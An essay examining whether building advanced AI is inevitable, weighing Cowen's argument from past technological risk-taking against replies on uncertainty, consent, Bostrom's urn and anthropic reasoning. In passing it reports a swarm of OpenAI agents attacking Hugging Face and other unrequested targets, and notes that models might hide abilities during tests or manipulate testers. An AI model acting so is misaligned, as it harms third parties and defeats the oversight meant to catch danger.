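# Has humanity already decided to build advanced AI? The argument from past risk-taking, and the case for restraint

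## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

Advanced artificial intelligence loosely means AI systems that would equal or outdo people at most intellectual work. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether anyone should build them, and under what conditions. The inevitability argument holds that this debate comes too late. Its premises are that humanity has always taken risks on new technologies and gained by it, that each technology grows out of earlier ones, that progress comes from countless scattered decisions, and that whoever stops loses out to competitors. If these are all true, nobody has a real decision left to make about whether to develop AI, and even a temporary halt is implausible.

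Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, put much of this into a short essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He posted it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it in the week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and spoke publicly about his fears.

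Cowen starts from the claim that most living Americans have taken for granted both American dominance, with the physical safety it brought, and the absence of radical technological change. He says AI is ending that technological calm, and he thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the geopolitical one. He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing, or of the fossil-fuel era, had much idea of what would follow. The press brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler along with the scientific revolution, and Cowen is sure that anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat". He concludes that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including human extinction, and that long chains of reasoning towards catastrophe mislead because destruction is so much easier to describe than a coherent world. He calls the right attitude "radical agnosticism". He does support work on alignment,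 the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and has funded some of it. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) describes him still challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions an investor could use.

Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. The stasis is ending anyway, he argues, so the useful question is whether people will gain anything from the change. He adds that AI may prolong American leadership, while waiting would mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation when governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He concludes, "We should take the plunge. We already have taken the plunge."

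The Free Press introduced the essay as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", which is stronger than most of what Cowen wrote. He warns what will happen "if we do nothing", and he asks whether Americans really want to press the button for a civilisation that turns away from more intelligence. In both remarks he assumes that the United States could abstain. He spends most of the essay arguing that abstaining would be a mistake, and claims only in a couple of sentences at the end that the choice has already been made.

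### The premises set out

Cowen's essay contains only part of the inevitability argument, and later writers supply the rest. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. *Track-record premise.* Humanity has repeatedly taken risks on new technologies and gained by it. Cowen states this outright, with fire and the printing press as his main cases.
2. *Cumulative premise.* Each technology follows from earlier ones, so what comes next is largely fixed. Cowen has nothing of the kind. The premise comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*.
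3. *Small-choices premise.* Progress results from many scattered decisions, so there is no single point at which to stop it. Cowen only hints at this, when he writes that "we designed/tolerated our decentralized society" in order to take such plunges.
4. *Competition premise.* Whoever declines a powerful technology loses to whoever adopts it. Cowen states it for the United States and China, Barnett and colleagues for every nation.

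*Conclusion.* No real decision remains about whether to develop advanced AI, and a pause is implausible.

The track-record premise fits oddly with the others. A good record of past gambles is a reason to choose the next one, but such a reason is useful only if people can still choose. The cumulative, small-choices and competition premises are meant to show that they cannot. A reader could reject the track-record premise because AI is unlike fire and still believe that someone will build AI, or accept the premise and still think a five-year halt is feasible.

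The competition premise is also not enough to establish the conclusion. If whoever declines AI loses to whoever adopts it, then a company or country that stops alone will lose. But the premise doesn't rule out all of them stopping together, because there would then be no adopter to lose to. The argument must also assume that the competitors cannot reach or enforce an agreement. Cowen states this assumption in one sentence, as a judgement about the diplomacy of 2023. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption, more than about competition itself. Few people deny the competition, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe has built a general theory of technological change around it.

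The small-choices premise has the least support in the texts, although it may be the premise that most people find natural. A research group publishes a method, a chip maker ships a faster processor, a bank buys a coding assistant, and none of them makes a decision about the future of AI. Cowen hints at this in half a sentence about a decentralised society, but he does not explain why a law or a treaty could not govern scattered decisions.

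### What the terms cover

Writers who call AI inevitable do not all mean the same kind of AI. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as developers build stronger ones. Cowen writes about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he describes as AI that is indistinguishable from human intelligence. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Arguing that companies will keep improving frontier AI for the next few years is fairly easy, but arguing that they will inevitably build superintelligence is harder, because nobody yet knows everything needed to build it.

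The terms for holding back also vary in strength. A *pause* is a temporary halt to some defined kind of AI development. It is unilateral when one developer stops alone and coordinated when several stop under an agreement. *Restraint* is broader and means a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that someone could pursue, whether for a time or indefinitely. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses "restraint" only for withholding a technology indefinitely and treats delay separately. Both definitions cover developing a technology but not releasing it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also distinguished development from release in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new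 capabilities from the public.

In 2026, AI executives took up the word *pacing* for a less strict proposal than a pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that under pacing, training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

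*Technological determinism* is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The inevitability argument relies on some form of determinism, but its adherents differ considerably in how much they accept. Cowen accepts relatively little, since he credits American society with designing, or at least tolerating, the arrangements that make plunges into new technology possible. A society that designed those arrangements could presumably have designed others.

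### Later versions

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil accept nearly all of the argument in an October 2025 essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs. They write that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation. They see humanity as less like a ship's captain than like a stream running into a valley, because people can put up barriers but the water still reaches the valley floor. They support this with a history of simultaneous inventions and failed prohibitions. The outcome they call inevitable is the full automation of human labour, because they think machines that replace workers will prove far more competitive than tools that assist them.

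They also limit the claim more than their title suggests. It applies only to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They grant that governments may manage to delay or regulate the use of even these, but they think nobody can forgo such a technology altogether. They treat whether full automation is good as a separate question, and they answer it by pointing to the benefits they expect, such as medical cures and material abundance. Unlike Cowen, they don't appeal to how earlier gambles turned out. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Mechanize and help "accelerate the inevitable".

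Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that took shape around 2022. Its adherents want technological progress, above all in AI, to go as fast as possible, and some of them describe the growth of intelligence as a tendency of nature that people ought to serve. The venture-capital firm a16z has taken a closely related position, calling the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children". This position emphasizes what people owe one another more than what will happen. a16z expects progress to accelerate "if we let it", which implies that people could prevent it. Accelerationists campaign against regulation because they think it could slow AI down. Someone can also want fast progress and still favor pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends a slower frontier under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth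 AI is fast AI".

The developer's version of the argument is that a company that fears AI should build it anyway, because "if we don't, someone else will". Amodei stated it in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". First, he argued, the formula for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves once the data and computing power exist, which is the cumulative premise applied to AI. Second, if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and no enforcement could make them stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing the coming period as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

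By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing. He still held that refusing to build AI might simply hand it to authoritarian powers, but he now said "we must slow the pace". Two developments had persuaded him: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He maintained that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. On this account, someone could reasonably have opposed delay when Cowen wrote and favour it three years later.

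The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), has the most recent wording. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that slowing down enough to steer safely is necessary. He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". So he regards Anthropic's participation as a choice, whether or not he thinks the world has one. His two claims about a pause need separate support, because whether rivals would carry on regardless bears on its feasibility, while the expected benefits of AI bear on its desirability.

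Other laboratory leaders moved the same way that autumn. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further some days earlier. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he both expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common. Pachocki also made a point that bears directly on the cumulative premise. As Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases it in *An Alien Mind*, people can steer progress in AI capabilities, and so far they have largely steered it towards recursive self-improvement. These are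 statements of intention, and the companies making them were still building frontier systems. But executives who propose to slow down together are no longer claiming that nobody can control the pace.

President Trump gave the plainest statement of the competition premise that month. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

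A more modest version claims only that a pause is improbable. The columnist James Pethokoukis favours continued progress and has long doubted that governments would do much to delay it. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) he lists his reasons: what he saw of attempts to regulate social media, the size of AI's potential benefits, political polarisation, an American administration he thinks incapable of a major governance effort, and competition with China. He also did not expect profit-seeking companies to act without government. These are facts about particular institutions at a particular time, and an election could change some of them. He went on to wonder whether executives' warnings, opposition to data centres and the attack by OpenAI's agents might produce an intentional slowdown after all. His version is the hardest to refute outright, but it does not support the statement that humanity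 has already decided. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from the same commercial pressures and concludes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes the incentives that companies follow.

### Where the argument comes from

The dispute is older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, argued in a 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine, "Can We Survive Technology?", that governments could not avert disaster by forbidding the most dangerous inventions. He thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ban one kind and keep the other, and wrote that "for progress there is no cure". He believed people could only rely on patient judgement from day to day. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy took the opposite side in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".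 He feared what genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might bring, saw no workable defence against them, and took nuclear and biological arms control as a model. Maas quotes his conclusion in *Paths Untaken*: "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that giving up whole fields would take something like a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people, though he accepted narrower prohibitions on particular dangerous applications. AI developers make a similar objection today. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations take up technology, objected that Joy had overlooked how institutions, markets and laws redirect technologies as they develop. Extrapolating from the technology alone, they argued, exaggerates both the danger and people's helplessness.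 Their objection counts against both Joy's alarm and determinism.

### Three conclusions that get run together

Cowen moves from "should" to "already have" within two sentences of his closing lines, and the same shift is common in the debate. The writers discussed here combine three claims in different ways: that someone will eventually build advanced AI, that nobody can delay it now, and that people ought to build it.

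| | Someone will build it eventually | Nobody can delay it now | People ought to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Takes it for granted | The United States could abstain, but the old stasis would end anyway | Yes |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes, because of physical and economic constraints | No, delay may be possible | Yes, and sooner rather than later |
| Amodei | Yes, with authoritarian states likely to do it if democracies do not | True of stopping; of slowing, he thought so in January 2026 but not by September | Yes, if developers can make it safe |
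| Joy | Not if people relinquish it | No | No, where the technology is too dangerous |

The claims need different evidence. Whether someone will eventually build advanced AI is a question about decades or centuries, and the cumulative premise is strongest over that timescale. If the knowledge and machinery keep accumulating, a prohibition has to hold in every generation, and a single lapse is enough to end it. Whether anybody can delay AI now depends on the present state of companies, supply chains and diplomacy, and the small-choices and competition premises apply to that question. Whether AI is worth building depends on how its benefits compare with its risks, and the track-record premise is an attempt to settle that from past experience.

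None of the three follows from another. Something can be unstoppable and still bad, as people commonly say of ageing. It is also possible to think a technology is well worth having but should be delayed. Maas notes that writers concerned with humanity's long-term future have generally thought that advanced AI will and should arrive eventually, and in the same essay he allows for delaying it until someone has overwhelming evidence of how to align it.

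The claim about delay matters most in practice, because a government or a company can act on it within a few years. Barnett and colleagues and Amodei agree that someone will build advanced AI and that it could do enormous good, but they disagree about the value of a short delay. Barnett and colleagues argue that postponing automation would postpone cures that could dramatically extend the lives of billions of people now living. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases, but he believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, this could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

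## Does having survived earlier risks justify taking this one?

People worried about AI mostly accept the facts behind the track-record premise. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the combined effect of past inventions on the human condition overwhelmingly positive. He notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and that incomes, living standards and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very capable AI to go badly by default, agreed with Cowen in 2023 that almost every major invention since fire had been good for people. He thought the same of most technologies that societies had stopped or slowed.

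The premise is strongest when its defenders admit the harm. Fire burned down cities, printed pamphlets contributed to Europe's wars of religion, and fossil fuels are heating the planet. A cautious adviser could have made a respectable case against each of them, but most people now are glad to have all three. John von Neumann was gloomy in 1955, but he thought the most hopeful sign was that humanity had faced similar tests before and had come through "after varying amounts of trouble". The scientist Michael Nielsen quotes that passage in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He came to doubt the wisdom of his own work on AI, but he too thinks that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology creates.

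A society that stops inventing also takes a risk, because it remains exposed to pandemics and wars. Cowen suggests that AI could help with other existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880, because they expect most economic growth to depend on AI before long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, since so much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. He calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter", according to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

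Some defenders of rapid development go further and deny that AI poses a new kind of danger. They argue that technology has always put "the world" at risk, if that means the world as people knew it at the time. The spread of farming brought large-scale war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations. It permanently ended many hunter-gatherer cultures, but humanity continued without them. These defenders argue that a world in which digital minds outnumber or even replace human beings could likewise be full of discovery and friendship.

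This defence undermines the premise it is meant to support. The people who gained from farming were not the hunter-gatherers who disappeared. Bostrom makes a similar point about European ships and weapons, which destroyed indigenous societies in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania that had no part in inventing them. If people today are in the same position as the hunter-gatherers, history gives them reason to expect to lose. Only someone content for AI to inherit the world could call that a success, and that is a value judgement which the history of past inventions cannot settle.

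### Uncertainty and the replies to Cowen

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen's "radical agnosticism" about AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

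Alexander then considers a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, which is that things that could kill everyone hardly ever do, so the starting estimate should be close to zero. He replies that the estimate depends on which past cases one counts. Of a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has followed an earlier human-like one, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests about 100%. Neither comparison is good, because *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and inventions like the printing press could not outthink people. Anyone who cites past cases as evidence first has to argue that AI resembles them in the respects that matter.

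Alexander argues that extinction doesn't have a probability of about 1% just because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. Nothing makes the outcomes equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more harmless stories about the starship. He adds that a lack of proof doesn't make the probability zero, and recalls doctors who said at the start of the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%.

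Cowen has a better point about long arguments. He mocks the nine-part case for catastrophe, and a chain of nine steps that are each 80% likely holds only about 13% of the time. Even so, 13% would be an alarming chance of extinction. Mowshowitz also denied that his case needed so many steps. He argued that if people build something that is smarter and faster than they are, can copy itself and pursues goals, it will probably end up in control of the future, and the details hardly affect this. A critic can dispute that claim, but only with arguments about AI. Radical agnosticism doesn't refute it, because someone who truly had no idea what would happen would have to give up confidence in safety as well as in doom.

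In *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz discusses Alexander's example of a security guard in a dull building. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he starts to assume it always is. Burglars try the building only once every decade or two, so he could be right for his entire career. His employer still gets nothing for his wages, because the guard's assumption is wrong only when there is a burglar, which is when the employer needs him. The rule that new technology turns out fine may fail in the same way.

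Cowen complained that such replies neither reasoned historically nor dealt with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to do both in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He agrees with Cowen that the benefits of AI will probably outweigh the harm, that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that the development of advanced AI is already under way, but he disputes Cowen's conclusion. If advanced AI will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built, he argues, the relevant history is the early Cold War, when false alarms, including one set off by stray geese, came close to starting a nuclear war. A country that builds such a weapon needs to be sure it can control it, and researchers did not know how to control AI systems more capable than themselves.

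Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years. He proposed a research effort on alignment as urgent as the American programme to speed up Covid vaccine production. He also wanted independent auditors to test powerful models, and developers to promise not to release any that showed catastrophic capabilities and failed safety checks. He thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little because companies would spend it preparing larger training runs, but that a pause might become necessary and feasible later. Amodei's 2026 pacing proposal, which also includes outside evaluators, has much in common with Aschenbrenner's proposals.

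Aschenbrenner also recalls that Germany's health minister went from treating Covid as nothing to worry about to treating it as inevitable within about two days in March 2020. Neither position required the minister to do anything. Aschenbrenner grants that Covid was in some sense inevitable, but says there were still many useful things to do about it.

### Mistakes that leave no survivors

People made most earlier technologies safe by fixing them after they failed. They rebuilt burned cities in brick, and manufacturers added seat belts after drivers died in crashes. Cowen's examples all followed this pattern. Even the worst failures left people elsewhere who could learn from them. Von Neumann already saw in 1955 that this was ending, because the effects of new technology had begun to reach the whole Earth, leaving no wider area to absorb them. A technology that killed everyone or took control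 away from them would leave nobody able to fix it.

The contrast is only partial, because fossil fuels were never fully correctable and AI has been correctable so far. Carbon dioxide from coal burned a century ago is still in the air. AI developers release models one after another and repair faults as they appear, which works for as long as the errors are small. People could still investigate the attack on Hugging Face that helped to change Amodei's mind. Häggström, writing in August 2025, accepts that testing and repair had worked until then, in the sense that no model had caused a disaster for society. He attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities. Testers cannot try every situation, a capable model might hide its abilities during a test, and a dangerously persuasive model could manipulate the people testing it.

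The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is the one clear precedent for risking all life on Earth. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and three of them studied the question more closely. Their report, dated 1946, after the test had already gone ahead, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it when they gave the order, so the good result doesn't show that they decided well.

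### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström opens his essay by asking the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint because nobody can reliably calculate the risk of a new AI model, the stakes are far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people at risk.

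The second difference is less clear than he suggests, since the possible benefits of AI are also far larger than saving five minutes. The third is harder to answer. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month without a catastrophe, but this doesn't show that the passengers should have agreed, because a driver who attempts a jump with a 1% risk of failure gets across 99 times in 100.

Requiring everyone's consent is unworkable, however. Häggström discusses an objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. If everyone affected by a large engineering project could refuse it, no such project would go ahead, and much of the progress that made people rich would never have happened. If some people cannot refuse, Hansson argues, it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective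 consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. He says nothing like this had happened when he wrote.

The lack of public consent to earlier inventions supports the track-record premise less than it seems to. Nobody voted for the printing press or the steam engine, but most earlier risks were local, so a person could sometimes move away from the mill or refuse to work in the mine, and people elsewhere lost nothing if it collapsed. Even so, many of those who bore the risks had no choice at all, and some were harmed so that others could gain. Inventors' history of imposing risks without asking is a reason to expect that they will do it again, but it doesn't justify their doing so.

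Another question is how small an imposed risk would have to be to be acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a great many for a single product. Häggström is reluctant to rely on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. He worries more about repeated risks. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's next model too. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of having survived would be less than one half.

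### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been especially careful, and he points out that a technology can't be uninvented.

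Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nothing known before then guaranteed that bombs would be hard to build, but it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have got out, and a few people would have used it to destroy cities.

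Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is a more exact version of this worry. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

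Critics have objected that the contents of the urn can change. A contributor to the discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* points out that drawing a white ball can lighten the balls that remain. Medical advances over the past century, for instance, have made a man-made pandemic less dangerous. Nielsen likewise thinks that the danger of an invention often depends on which defences people have already developed, though he suspects that some inventions would be ruinous whatever came first. On this view, the order of invention matters a good deal, and it could be worthwhile to delay one technology until another is ready. Bostrom says that full protection against the worst black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance, but *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that this would not help even if such balls exist.

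Bostrom also overstates the role of luck. In the same paper, he partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Part of humanity's good record therefore comes from restraint, and that part is not a fair argument for rushing ahead.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that twenty past technologies each had an independent 5% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all twenty would be 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, compared with 100% if they had all been perfectly safe. Surviving all twenty therefore favours "no risk" over "5% each" by less than three to one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still give the 5% version a probability of about 26%.

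| Risk from each technology | Chance of surviving 20 | Chance of surviving 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 50% | about one in a million | practically none |

Surviving all hundred inventions in Alexander's example makes an average risk of 5% hard to believe, although 1% remains quite plausible. But most inventions on any such list, like the bicycle, could never have ended civilisation, so surviving them is no evidence about the ones that could. If only nuclear weapons and engineered germs belong on the list, we would have a 90% chance of surviving both even if each carried a 5% risk.

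A deeper objection is that survivors would find a clean record however high the risk had been. At 50% per technology, only about one civilisation in a million would get through all twenty, yet its historians would look back on twenty successes, like ours. Philosophers call this an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence is skewed because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate catastrophes that would destroy the observers. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), considers the asteroid, 10 to 20 kilometres across, that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Only a narrow range of impacts at that time could have led to modern humans, so any humans looking back would find an impact within that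 range. If this reasoning holds for technology, the clean record is no evidence that the risks were low, because anyone alive to check it was certain to find it clean.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and any eruption may end all life. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, counts the past eruptions to estimate how likely they are. Thomas agrees that, given that life has survived, the true rate is probably higher than the one Jack sees, because planets with more eruptions are less likely to still have life. But life's long survival is also evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so Jack's simple count is a reliable guide.

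He supports this with an analogy. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, but the dog never does. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, because the chance of a bark depends only on the number of heads. A fatal eruption is like a bark. Thomas then imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety and whose existence doesn't depend on the volcano. She should also rely on the count, and he sees no good reason for Jack, who knows the same history, to reach a different answer.

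The opposing view often relies on a comparison with fishing. A net with six-inch holes can't catch small fish, so their absence from the catch is no evidence of how many are in the pond. Thomas replies that it depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Jack's late place in history is evidence of a low rate of fatal eruptions in the same way, because a high rate would have made it very unlikely that anyone lived so late.

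Thomas has the stronger argument, and research on natural risks gives him some support. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to calculate that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They also test whether selection effects could bias this estimate. They find that in a very dangerous world, the few who survived to develop science would usually have done so early and so have a short history, which means a long history is still evidence of low natural risk. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limit by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if intelligence takes a nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

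So the figures in the table still hold, and by them a 50% risk from each past technology is not believable, but a 1% risk is quite believable. That isn't enough for Cowen's argument, because even a 1% risk is the taxi driver's gamble with all of humanity in the car. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also warn that their guarantee does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. Superintelligence would be another such danger, so the guarantee would not cover it either.

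### Habit and decision

Even a perfect record would not show that anyone has decided to build advanced AI. A habit helps other people predict a choice, but the person choosing still has to look at the current facts. Someone who has taken the same train to work for twenty years will probably take it tomorrow, and colleagues can plan around that. But if the commuter hears in the morning that the line has flooded, those twenty years are no reason to set out.

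Humanity's habit is also looser than a commuter's. The people who took up printing or coal were deciding about books and engines, mostly for themselves, and they could not commit anyone to a technology they had never imagined. Governments and scientists have also held back several powerful technologies. Alexander reverses Cowen's account of American society, joking that its real talent is for "strangling innovation". Both are generalising about the same country, and an observer could use either habit to forecast what it will do about AI. Aschenbrenner forecast in 2023 that humanity would go ahead with advanced AI, and in the same essay he proposed audits that would keep a dangerous model from release.

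## Does cumulative progress settle what gets built, and when?

The cumulative premise starts from the fact that inventors can't use a part that doesn't exist yet. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed this into a general theory, arguing that inventors create new technologies by combining earlier ones, and that each new technology can then become part of later ones. One of his examples is radio, whose steps could not have happened in the opposite order. Around 1912 engineers combined the triode, an early vacuum tube, with other components to make an amplifier. They then used amplifiers to build oscillators, which produce a steady radio wave, and with these they could broadcast speech.

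Arthur's theory also helps explain why invention speeds up. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs, and twenty can form 190. If combinations can contain two or more parts, ten parts allow 1,013 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. Most of these would be useless. But the same arithmetic is a problem for the cumulative premise, because the possibilities grow much faster than the number of people who could try them. Past progress determines which technologies are within reach, but inventors and their backers still have to leave nearly all of them untried.

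Barnett and colleagues think people have very little freedom to choose what gets built, or when. They borrow the idea of a "tech tree" from strategy games, where a player must unlock one technology before reaching the next, and say humanity's tree is "discovered, not forged". Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. They go from such cases to the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their evidence is that separate inventors, and even separate civilisations, keep arriving at the same technologies.

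### Inventions made twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day.

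Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. The writer Kevin Kelly explains in *Progression of the Inevitable* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

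Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), calling multiple discovery the normal pattern and discoveries made by only one person the exceptions that need explaining. He argued persuasively that a discovery may look unique only because rivals heard about it and gave up. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings in physics and chemistry, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Merton also noticed that people had repeatedly discovered multiple discovery itself, and Merton (1963) lists historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among them.

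In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. Later determinists tend to drop the second condition. Although knowledge can accumulate without anyone planning it, investigators need salaries and equipment, so somebody has to decide that their problem is worth funding.

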